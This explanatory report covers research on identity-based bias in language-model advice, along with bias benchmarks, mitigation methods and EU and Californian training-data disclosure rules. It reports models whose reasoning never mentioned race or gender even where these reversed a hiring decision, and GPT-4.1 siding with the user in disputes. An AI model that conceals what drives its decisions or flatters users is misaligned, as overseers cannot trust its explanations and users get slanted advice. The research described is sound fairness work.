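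The questions covered five subjects: whether a symptom needs medical attention, what starting salary to request, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, and politically charged facts about topics such as climate change. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a single dollar figure. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability of each answer, so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer.

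A model counted as sensitive to an identity on a given question if its answers differed significantly between that group and a reference group. Llama 3 treated Black and white users differently on just under half of the 102 medical questions. On some subjects, the models were sensitive to gender or to the user being Black on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce significant differences on about 5% of questions.

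The salary results only partly match the name-based audits. Both models suggested lower salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same job and qualifications, and lower salaries to older users. But Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men.

On medical questions, both models were more likely to tell users from most non-white groups to seek care than they were to tell white users, but less likely to tell users of mixed ethnicity. They were also less likely to tell older users to see a doctor for the same symptom, which is worrying because serious illness becomes more common with age. A doctor had checked the symptoms to make sure the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

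### Frequent differences, mostly small

The sensitivity figures count questions and don't measure the size of the difference, which was usually small. The largest average salary gap was a little over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, the average shifts by gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move the probability of a "yes" from 50% to at most about 52.5%.

The model's answers to the medical and legal questions were also unusually easy to change. Kearney and colleagues combined each symptom with several durations and phrasings, then kept the version for which the model's answer was least certain. They chose a US city for each legal question in the same way. "Just under half" therefore applies to borderline questions, and the share is probably lower for everyday ones.

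It is also uncertain what the models were reacting to. The chats came from different people and differed in subject as well as style, so the study is not a counterfactual audit. In two of its three conversation types, PRISM asked participants to discuss their values or something controversial. The researchers controlled for conversation type but not topic, and they accept that some users may have stated their identity outright. Most Black participants came from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to Black Americans.

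A user who gets worse advice is affected much the same whether her grammar or her earlier questions caused it, but the cause matters to a developer. A filter that hides names would not address either one.

The salary gaps here are much smaller than the $1,594 to $15,915 that Born and colleagues found with names and pronouns. The studies used different models and different requests. Kearney and colleagues told the model the job, the kind of company, the city, and the user's education and experience, while the negotiation requests left most of this out. Foltyn and Olsson found that the gender gap in investment advice also shrank when the request included more information about the investor.

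### OpenAI's test on real requests

Developers can test their models on requests from real users. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person chatting, as opposed to someone the model is asked to rank or judge.

The researchers took the first message of a conversation and generated new answers to it, varying only the user's stored name. They used only the first message because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next. A second language model then compared an answer given to a woman's name with one given to a man's, without being told which was which. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither.

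The researchers had to hide the names from the grader. When they revealed the names, the grader labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the names.

Answers also vary by chance, so the researchers subtracted the reverse stereotypes from the forward ones. One user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model gives the education answer to women with probability *p* and to men with probability *q*. The score for this request is

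$$\underbrace{p(1-q)}_{\text{stereotype}}-\underbrace{q(1-p)}_{\text{reverse}}=p-q$$

If both probabilities are 50%, a quarter of pairs look like a stereotype and another quarter look like the reverse, so the score is zero. If they are 60% and 40%, the shares are 36% and 16%, so the score is 20%. The score measures the same kind of difference as the advice gap, but it uses a grader's judgment instead of a dollar figure.

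Across random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all the models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes generally scored lower than gender ones, but the grader's ratings matched human ratings less closely for race. The accuracy and clarity of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

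The method can detect bias when there is a lot of it. On four tasks, models showed roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias before reinforcement learning (the later part of post-training) as they did when finished.

### Could a salary gap hide behind 0.1%?

A rate below 0.1% and the salary audits could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because random prompts include a lot of code and homework, where the user's gender hardly matters. Anthropic classed about 6% of Claude conversations as requests for personal guidance. If ChatGPT's share were similar and every stereotype fell within it, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean a rate of 1.7% within advice. Eloundou and colleagues broke their results down into 66 narrower tasks, such as creating a résumé, but these covered only about a third of prompts. They avoided "advice" as a category because it was too vague.

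The grader may also miss the kind of bias that Born and colleagues measured, because it compares only two answers at a time and is instructed to disregard minor differences. With the largest salary gap in the negotiation audit, a random man would get a higher figure than a random woman about 65% of the time. The grader would report a net rate of 30% if it counted every higher figure for a man as a stereotype, but almost nothing if it dismissed a few thousand dollars as minor. The same salaries could therefore pass or fail depending on how large a difference the grader treats as minor.

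Unlike the outside audits, the study reports how often the model has access to the user's name, which was in about 15% of ChatGPT chats in 2024. A bias triggered only by names could not have affected the other 85%, though pronouns, stated facts and writing style could still have revealed similar information about the user. Outsiders cannot measure such figures themselves. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that deployers should disclose information about their users and about how they personalise answers.

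### What developers publish with new models

OpenAI used a shorter version of the name test in its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. The user gives a name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale, and GPT-4o grades the difference between answers to male and female names. The test has over 600 prompts, chosen to be about ten times as likely to produce bias as ordinary traffic, so OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

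That correction may understate bias in newer models. OpenAI chose the prompts because GPT-4o mini gave biased answers to them. A later model with different weaknesses could do well on these prompts but badly on others outside the set. Dividing by ten also assumes that the hard prompts exaggerate every model's bias by the same factor.

The card's bias section contains only this test, which covers harmful stereotypes linked to male and female names but leaves out ethnicity, age, income and disability. The section does not report whether the model suggests different salaries or levels of medical urgency.

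OpenAI also included a first-person fairness test in the card for GPT-5.5. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for a more capable model, has no bias section, though it covers health, hallucinations, alignment and security at length. Its health scores measure the quality of the answers without comparing users of different sexes or ethnicities. OpenAI may still run the name test internally, but readers can't tell from the card whether the newer model is more or less biased than GPT-5.6.

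Anthropic has used a different measure, BBQ, in the system cards of several Claude models.

### How BBQ and CrowS-Pairs turn answers into scores

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about people, covering nine kinds of identity. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something stereotyped. For example, a man and a woman have both met a recruiter, and the question is who asked about part-time hours. The model can choose the man, the woman, or "not enough information". In the ambiguous version, "not enough information" is correct. A second version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype.

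The bias score uses only the answers that name a person:

$$s = 2\times\frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers naming a person}}-1$$

The bias score *s* counts only answers other than "not enough information". It runs from −1, when all of these answers go against the stereotype, to +1, when all of them follow it. For ambiguous questions, *s* is then multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions and correctly chooses "not enough information" 95 times. If four of the other five answers follow the stereotype, *s* is 0.6 and the final score is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03.

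The model's score of 0.03 is excellent for a quiz, but it got that score by declining to guess. When it did give an answer, it followed the stereotype four times out of five. An adviser usually has to give an answer. A user who asks what salary to request, for example, wants a number.

The CrowS-Pairs score doesn't reflect how strongly a model favors stereotypes. A sentence pair counts the same whether the model gives the stereotyped version a 1% higher probability or ten times the probability. The test also requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which companies seldom release for their commercial chatbots, so outsiders usually cannot run it on them.

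Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) object in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* that existing benchmarks use templates or restrictive multiple-choice questions and miss the complexity of real use. They propose having software write realistic, open-ended questions and vary the user's identity in them. Zhang and colleagues note that most fairness test sets are also limited to English.

### Do good scores go with even-handed advice?

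The most direct test would be to score about twenty models on BBQ, run a salary audit on the same models, and check whether the two rankings agree. None of the audits described so far did this, but some measured two kinds of bias in the same models, and the results often diverged.

The models in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* were even-handed on factual questions but not on salaries. GPT-4o did much better on two popular fairness tests than on the difference-awareness questions from Wang and colleagues.

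A model can also do worse on a bias benchmark than in practical use. According to Eloundou and colleagues, Morehouse and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 encoded biases but that these had no strong effect on tasks such as evaluating cover letters. A benchmark score, good or bad, therefore does not prove how fair a model's advice is. Benchmarks can still catch a model that openly stereotypes people, but they are a poor substitute for asking the model the questions that users ask.

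### Whether people follow the advice

Biased advice changes a person's pay or health only if they act on it. The evidence cited earlier on whether people act on such advice is conflicting, and Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

People using a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or any other source they liked. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than the people without them. Some users left out important details, and some did not follow a correct suggestion.

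The experiment is relevant to interpreting the medical audits, although it did not test bias. Those audits give the model a complete and tidy description of the patient. Real users decide what to mention, and how fully they describe a problem may vary with age or education. This could widen the gap between groups even if the model ignored identity. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or less education. However, users who disregard much of what they read would also disregard some of the biased advice.

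Eloundou and colleagues report that Goh and colleagues (2023) studied clinicians making decisions with ChatGPT's help and found that it did not introduce or worsen racial or gender bias. Doctors' training lets them reject a poor suggestion, so the result may not hold for patients.

A fairly simple experiment could test this for salaries. Researchers could randomly give women who are about to negotiate either the figure a model suggests to women or the one it suggests to men, then record what they ask for. If the suggestions differed by $5,820 and the two groups' average requests differed by $2,000, about a third of the gap would have carried over into what the women asked for. Any effect on their pay would also depend on how employers responded.

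### Small gaps multiplied by millions of users

Eloundou and colleagues argue that biases too subtle for any one user to notice could still reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of people. The negotiation audit found an average salary gap of $5,820, which allows a rough calculation. If the model knows the user's gender in 15% of chats, and a third of the gap carries over into what women request, the average woman who asks for advice would request $291 less. That is small next to a salary, but it adds up to $2.9 billion across ten million women. Most of them would request the same amount as before, and the rest would request $1,940 less.

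Every input to this calculation is doubtful. The 15% is a 2024 figure for names in ChatGPT, and the one-third is invented. If the calculation used Llama 3's answers from the writing-style study, the gender gap would be a few hundred dollars at most and would favour women.

If one popular model disadvantages a group and another favours it, the effects partly cancel across the population, though not for people who use only one of them. In the writing-style study, the two models tended to favour and disadvantage the same groups on medical questions (correlation 0.68). On legal questions, groups favoured by one model tended to be disadvantaged by the other (−0.52). Medical bias is therefore more likely than legal bias to add up across models, at least if other models behave like these two.

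How much a small gap matters also depends on the question the user asks. *HALF* (2025), a scheme that weights fairness tests by the harm that bias could cause, puts general-purpose chatbots in its mildest category, with a third of the weight of the most severe one, on the grounds that users typically have other sources of information and understand the system's limitations. But most US adults in the poll described earlier did not know that chatbot advice can be biased, and some Claude users had no professional to ask. The same chatbot may help with a birthday poem and advise on chest pain, so it makes more sense to weight tests by the question than by the product.

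Artificial prompts with little detail may exaggerate the gap for users who explain their situation, but they are a better guide to the gap for someone who types one line, has her name stored in the chatbot's memory, and accepts the first number it gives her.

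## What reduces bias in advice, and what does it cost?

Developers can try to reduce bias at every stage of building a model, from choosing the training text to altering the finished model's internal signals. Early fixes are expensive to test because each test requires training a new model. Later fixes are cheaper to test, but some stop working when the request changes.

### Filtering the training text

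A developer can drop or rewrite objectionable text before training starts. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found a way to test this with little computing, using small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered. Training one BabyLM took about 30 hours of graphics-chip time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older Google model. The researchers first applied several known methods of reducing bias to both kinds of model and found that the models' bias and language skills shifted in similar ways.

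Across 16 standard models, those with better language skills tended to have higher bias scores (correlation 0.75). A remedy can therefore lower a model's bias score just by making the model worse at language, so experiments that test remedies need to control for language ability.

About 3.4% of the sentences in the BabyLM text were toxic or hateful. Removing them lowered the bias scores significantly and the language scores slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered the language scores just as much but lowered the bias scores less, so the drop in bias came from removing toxic content and not just from having less text.

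The researchers also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite the toxic sentences politely. This preserved the smaller model's language skills but barely reduced bias. The researchers suspect that Llama added biases of its own. The instruction to keep each sentence's meaning may also have preserved stereotypes in politer wording.

### Adding copies with the groups swapped

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence that mentions a man or a woman, with the genders swapped. Suppose the training text contains this sentence:

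- He is a manager and wants stock options, and she is a parent and wants shorter hours.

The developer adds this copy:

- She is a manager and wants stock options, and he is a parent and wants shorter hours.

The table counts how often the text makes each association.

| Association | Original only | Original and copy |
|---|---|---|
| Man is a manager who wants stock options | 1 | 1 |
| Woman is a manager who wants stock options | 0 | 1 |
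| Woman is a parent who wants shorter hours | 1 | 1 |
| Man is a parent who wants shorter hours | 0 | 1 |
| Manager wants stock options | 1 | 2 |
| Parent wants shorter hours | 1 | 2 |

Together, the two sentences no longer link gender to either role, but they still link parents to shorter hours. If women mention their children more often than men do when asking for career advice, a model trained on this text could still steer more women toward shorter hours. A counterfactual audit that changed only the user's name would not detect this.

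If the software swaps "he" and "she" but leaves names unchanged, the text can also still link "James" to management. But swapping does make men and women equally common in the text, which removing stereotypes would not.

Trhlik and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of sentences to the BabyLM text, which made it about 59% larger. They kept the amount of training the same, so the model saw each sentence about 13 times instead of 20. The model learned some features of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and its bias stayed clearly lower. Adding the same number of random duplicate sentences slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only a little.

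In another version, a language model rewrote the text and changed references to race and gender at random, without adding copies. This reduced bias more than swapping did and slightly improved language skills.

Indiscriminate swapping also creates false statements. "She was six months pregnant" becomes "he was six months pregnant", and "the firm paid women less than men" becomes "the firm paid men less than women". A model trained on both versions of the second sentence may be less likely to warn a woman about pay discrimination. The developer therefore needs exceptions for facts that depend on sex, and someone has to decide which facts those are.

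### Training on preferred answers

During post-training, a developer can reward answers that avoid stereotypes. This works well against explicit bias, meaning agreement with an openly stated stereotype. It works less well against implicit bias, which appears when a model makes stereotyped associations in a task that doesn't mention the stereotype. (Here the two terms describe the model's answers, not identity cues.)

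In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. To measure explicit bias, they asked the model how strongly it agreed with statements such as "black" is related to "revolver". To measure implicit bias, they asked it to assign "black" and "white" to words such as "revolver" and "wallet". A model with no preference would pair "black" with the negative word, in this case "revolver", half the time.

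| Test | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training almost eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much worse. The researchers examined the internal signals of a smaller Llama 3 model and found that, after post-training, it mostly represented "black" and "white" in these tasks as colours. They suggest that the model's learned caution about race is therefore never triggered.

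The result may be weaker evidence of how models treat Black users than it seems. English links the colour black with gloom and danger in phrases that have nothing to do with race. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the finished model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, a tilt in the opposite direction. Prompts to advisory models usually contain names and life stories, not the bare words "black" and "white".

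*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of implicit bias in tasks closer to advice. The study tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ. But when asked which member of a married couple, Julia or Ben, should lead each of two workshops, it tended to give the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. Across the eight models, decisions showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

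These tasks make the model choose between two people, so even a slight preference determines the answer. When someone asks for advice about herself, the model doesn't have to compare her with anyone, so a preference could affect the advice much less.

More post-training can reduce implicit bias. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as races. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to about 42%, and explicit bias fell too. However, some versions of the trained model left the question unanswered more often. After training that adjusted all of the model's layers (its successive stages of processing), it responded with positive remarks but no answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. Adjusting only the early layers kept this to 3.7%.

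### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction in the prompt, such as "do not let race or gender influence your answer". A deployer can add one in a minute without access to the model's internals.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on models that decided which job applicants to interview. With a short, simple prompt, the instructions kept interview rates for Black and white applicants with the same résumé less than two percentage points apart. When the prompt also included the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

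Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the models' explanations mentioned race or gender, including Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in the 63 cases where changing the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed its decision.

The gaps consistently favoured Black and female applicants, even after the researchers removed diversity language from the company description. This looks like overcorrection, in which a remedy replaces one bias with the opposite one. But the prompts in these comparisons all included an anti-bias instruction, which may have caused the gaps or merely failed to prevent them. Either way, the result matters for advisory models because their deployers also add pages of company text to the system prompt.

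There is clearer evidence of overcorrection in Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to award a scholarship. Each decision appeared in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus a "blinded" version that mentioned neither. They then measured how far each answer was from the answer to the blinded version, in log odds:

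| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

A shift of 3.85 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%, but would hardly affect an answer already near certain. All three instructions moved the answers further from the blinded ones. They reduced the differences between groups somewhat, but both models still favoured Black people.

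Both results are possible because a model can treat two groups alike and still answer both differently than it would if it didn't know their identity. Suppose it would approve 40% of applications with gender hidden. If an instruction makes it approve 70% of applications from men and 70% from women, there is no gap between the groups, but the instruction has changed the standard for approval.

GPT-4.1 at first favoured men for the scholarship. When told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender, it favoured women, and by a wider margin.

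Each instruction adds text to the prompt, so some of the difference from the blinded answers may come from the model's ordinary sensitivity to wording. That would still be a problem for a deployer who expected the instruction to change only the bias.

### Hiding the user's identity

Removing identity cues before the request reaches the model is more reliable, because a name the model never receives cannot cause a gap in its advice.

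Hiding a person's race and gender from a model requires leaving them out of the prompt. Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 a scenario that included these details, followed by a version without them, and told it to consider only the second. Its answers no longer differed significantly between groups, but they were still 7.25 away from the answers it gave when it never saw the details, which was further than with no instruction.

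The researchers then gave each model the answer of a blinded copy of itself. They presented the scenario without race and gender to the same model in a new conversation, then passed its answer back to the original conversation. Both models usually adopted that answer. The differences between groups were no longer significant, and the answers were closer to the blinded ones than with any of the instructions.

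This method requires at least one extra call to the model, which adds cost and delay. It also depends on removing the cues correctly. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 decide whether to consult a copy, it did so in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender. Its requests never named the person's race or gender, but a third of them still included a gendered pronoun.

Other details can reveal a person's identity even after the name and pronouns are gone. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. A user's writing style and earlier conversations can give similar clues, which software can't easily remove without rewriting everything the user has said.

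Removing too much personal detail makes the advice worse. A pregnant woman with a headache needs advice that takes the pregnancy into account. Wang and colleagues report that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, which could lead a recruit to train for the wrong test. A woman who suspects that her employer underpays women needs to be able to mention that suspicion when she asks for advice.

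An advisory model could use a blinded copy for only part of a question. If a pregnant woman asks what salary to request and when to tell her new employer about the pregnancy, the copy could suggest a salary based on her job, city and experience. The model could then advise on leave and timing from the original conversation, which includes the pregnancy. Christian and Mazor leave selective blinding to future work.

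### Editing the model's internal signals

A developer with access to the model's internals can alter how the model processes the request without changing the request itself. At each layer, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The difference between the average activations for texts about men and those for texts about women defines a direction associated with gender.

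Karvonen and Marks moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (with length 1), *v·u* is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If activations for texts about men average 3 along this direction and those for texts about women average 1, every activation's position along it becomes 2. The rest of the activation stays the same.

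The researchers did this for race and gender in four open models. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5 points, even with the company descriptions that had made the written instructions ineffective. The edit also worked when the college was the only hint of the applicant's race. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples, so the edit was not tailored to these résumés.

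The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU probably doesn't measure whether an edited model still gives appropriate advice to a pregnant user, since few exam questions depend on who is asking. Companies that use a model through a commercial service usually can't make this edit because they can't access the model's activations.

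Sun and colleagues reduced bias by doing the reverse. When they inserted the internal signal for race into the word-pairing task, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. One explanation that fits both experiments is that post-training teaches a model to correct for racial bias when the signal for race is strong enough. Strengthening the signal would then trigger this correction in the word-pairing task, where it was missing. In hiring, where names already reveal race, the correction may turn into favouritism, which removing the signal would remove. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that the right edit depends on the task.

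### Fixing one bias and worsening another

A remedy aimed at one group can change how the model treats others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, applied four remedies to ten small models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession each time. They scored each of the 160 results on all four categories of the StereoSet benchmark, using a measure that combines bias with basic language ability:

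$$\text{score} = L\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

*L* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped sentence. A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If a remedy brings *S* to a perfect 50 but lowers *L* to 70, the overall score falls to 70 even though the model is less biased.

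The targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. In the other categories, 31.5% of the scores became significantly worse. For example, remedies for racial bias lowered the score for professions by 3.2 points on average.

An instruction in the prompt reduced the preference for stereotypes in the targeted category in 45% of runs. A remedy with no effect would do about as well, because random variation lowers the preference as often as it raises it. However, seven of the ten models had not been through the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions, which put prompts at a disadvantage. The most successful remedy, which edits the model's weights, reduced the preference in 72.5% of runs. But it was trained on StereoSet examples, so it may not work as well on other questions.

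The side effects may also differ in advice. The hiring models favoured women, while the models that gave salary advice in the study by Born and colleagues favoured men. A developer that corrected the hiring bias by making a model generally less favourable to women could worsen the bias in salary advice.

### Which remedies have changed advice

The evidence for changing the training text comes entirely from benchmarks. Trhlik and colleagues could not have tested career advice because BabyLMs are too limited to give it, and they recommend checking promising methods on larger models.

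In OpenAI's test with real requests, the later part of post-training greatly reduced harmful gender stereotypes on four tasks. But post-training does not eliminate bias, since the four models that suggested lower salaries to women had all been through it.

Prompt instructions have changed GPT-4o's medical recommendations, but the hiring experiments show that this benefit can easily disappear. Blinding and internal edits have changed decisions about people, which are closer to advice than sentence pairs are. Christian and Mazor also tested blinding on 60 personal disputes in which the user asked whose side the model would take. GPT-4.1 normally favoured the user, and when told not to, it favoured the other person. When it was given the verdict of a copy that had not been told which side was the user's, it followed that verdict 79% of the time and favoured the user much less. It still followed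 verdicts that favoured the user more often than those that did not.

For a salary adviser, blinding is the most promising of these methods, because the right figure rarely depends on the user's identity. Asking users for more information could also help, since the gender gap in investment advice shrank when users described their circumstances.

A developer could test either remedy by repeating the negotiation audit with and without it. The comparison should include a user of unstated gender, because a remedy could close the gap by lowering men's figures instead of raising women's. It should also cover the ranking of the 25 employment terms, because a developer could equalise salaries and leave differences in the other terms.

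## What must developers disclose about training data, and what have they disclosed?

Researchers could trace stereotypes from training text to output in OLMo 7B, but not in the leading commercial chatbots, because the companies keep their training text private. The EU's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) now require these companies to at least describe that text.

### The EU rule

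Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training when they put a model on the EU market. The summary must follow a standard template, which the European Commission published in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers of free, open-source models must also complete the template.

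The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

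The Commission's list of people who might use the summaries starts with copyright owners, who need to know whether a company trained on their work. The Commission also expects that a company building a product on someone else's model could use the summary to judge how diverse the training data is, and then take steps against discrimination where appropriate. Article 53(1)(d) doesn't require anyone to take those steps, and the EU's duties on bias are in other provisions.

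The summary has to cover every stage of training, including post-training. It doesn't have to cover input the model receives while in use, such as retrieved documents, unless the model learns from it. The Commission accepts that this material can significantly influence the output, and lets providers describe it voluntarily. A deployer's system prompt and a user's stored profile would therefore normally fall outside the summary, although both can change the advice.

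### What a provider must say about each source

The right-hand column of this table marks whether an honest and complete answer could tell a reader anything about stereotypes.

| Part of the template | What the provider must disclose | Relevant to stereotypes? |
|---|---|---|
| All training data | Size in one of three broad bands, types of content, languages, and sometimes demographic details | Yes, if it includes demographic details |
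| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest | Yes |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | No |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Slightly |
| Websites the provider scraped | Crawlers used, dates, kinds of site and content, and the most-scraped domain names | Yes |
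| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which products | Slightly |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | Slightly |
| Other sources, including human ratings | A description in words | Yes, if it describes the raters |
| Processing | Respect for copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Hardly |

The name of a public dataset is probably the most useful disclosure, because researchers can download the dataset and count how often each occupation appears with female words, as Thaler and colleagues did with Dolma. But a provider has to name only "large" public datasets, those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that it used. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave any dataset smaller than 300 billion tokens unnamed. A collection of career columns would never reach that size, even if the model learned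 a lot from it about what women ask for at work.

A provider must list the top 10% of domain names among the websites it scraped itself, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. A large company that scraped a million sites would have to name 100,000 of them. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer, so a start-up that scraped the same million sites would name 1,000. Either list would show which parenting forums, newspapers and job sites supplied the most text.

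Providers have to disclose the least about licensed data. A provider that licensed a newspaper's archive from the 1950s, for example, has to disclose only that it licensed some text. The Commission reasons that copyright owners already know about the contracts they signed. This makes sense for copyright but not for bias, because a woman who gets career advice shaped by that archive was not party to the contract and may not know the archive was used.

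The template mentions demographics twice. In the general section, the provider describes demographic features of the data where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give, so a provider that never measured them has nothing to report. In the section on scraped websites, the provider must describe the content's "geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics", and the word "or" seems to let it describe only the languages.

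Providers also don't have to disclose how much of each source they used. Two developers might train on the same forum and encyclopedia, one using nine times as much forum text as encyclopedia text and the other the reverse, and fill in the template identically. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for choosing broad ranges over the precise figures on size and composition that Open Future had proposed.

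The amount of a source that a developer keeps can also matter, as it did when Yahia and colleagues varied the strictness of an educational filter. A provider that uses part of a large public dataset only has to give its "general approach" to selecting that part, so developers that kept the top 10% and the top 3% of a collection could both truthfully write that they had filtered for educational content.

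### California's twelve items

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The developer of a generative AI system must post a description of the training data on its website before making the system available to Californians, whether or not it charges for it. The law reaches back to systems that came out, or changed substantially, on or after 1 January 2022, so it covers ChatGPT from its first version. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces the twelve items that the description must include:

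| Item | Relevant to stereotypes? |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Yes |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose | Slightly |
| Number of data points, which may be a general range | No |
| Types of data points, including the labels used | Yes |
| Whether there is copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | No |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | No |
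| Whether there is personal information | No |
| Whether there is aggregate information about consumers | No |
| Any cleaning or other changes, and their purpose | Yes |
| When the developer collected the data | Slightly |
| When the developer first used the data | No |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Slightly |

Readers could learn the most about bias from the item on cleaning, which requires a developer to give the purpose of changes to its datasets, such as removing toxic sentences or adding gender-swapped copies. If human raters labeled answers as helpful, polite or biased, the labels could also show whether the developer had asked them to look for bias.

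The collection dates are less useful than they look because they record when the developer gathered the text, not when someone wrote it. A Victorian novel scraped in 2024 is dated 2024. None of the twelve items requires the developer to state which languages, countries or groups of people the data represents, so the Californian law requires even less on this point than the EU template.

The three exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal entity. A salary coach or a health chatbot would not qualify for any of them.

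*Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) says the law also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model. A start-up that turns an open model into a public career adviser by training it on thousands of coaching sessions would therefore have to describe those sessions. This could be more informative than a description of the original model's data, because the sessions closely resemble the advice users will get. The paper adds that the state may be able to enforce the disclosure duty through California's Unfair Competition Law.

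The legal definition of training is unusually broad. It includes "testing, validating, or fine tuning", according to a note in the National Law Review. Read literally, this means that a developer that tests its model with a set of questions about bias must include that set in its description of the training data, though it does not have to publish the model's score.

The law firm Perkins Coie quotes a statement that the bill is meant, among other things, to let people compare competing systems and take measures against a system's shortcomings. The law requires only a "high-level summary", so whether people can do this depends on how much detail developers include.

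### Who has published

The big developers were slow to use the EU template. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that the leading developers had still published no summaries to assess.

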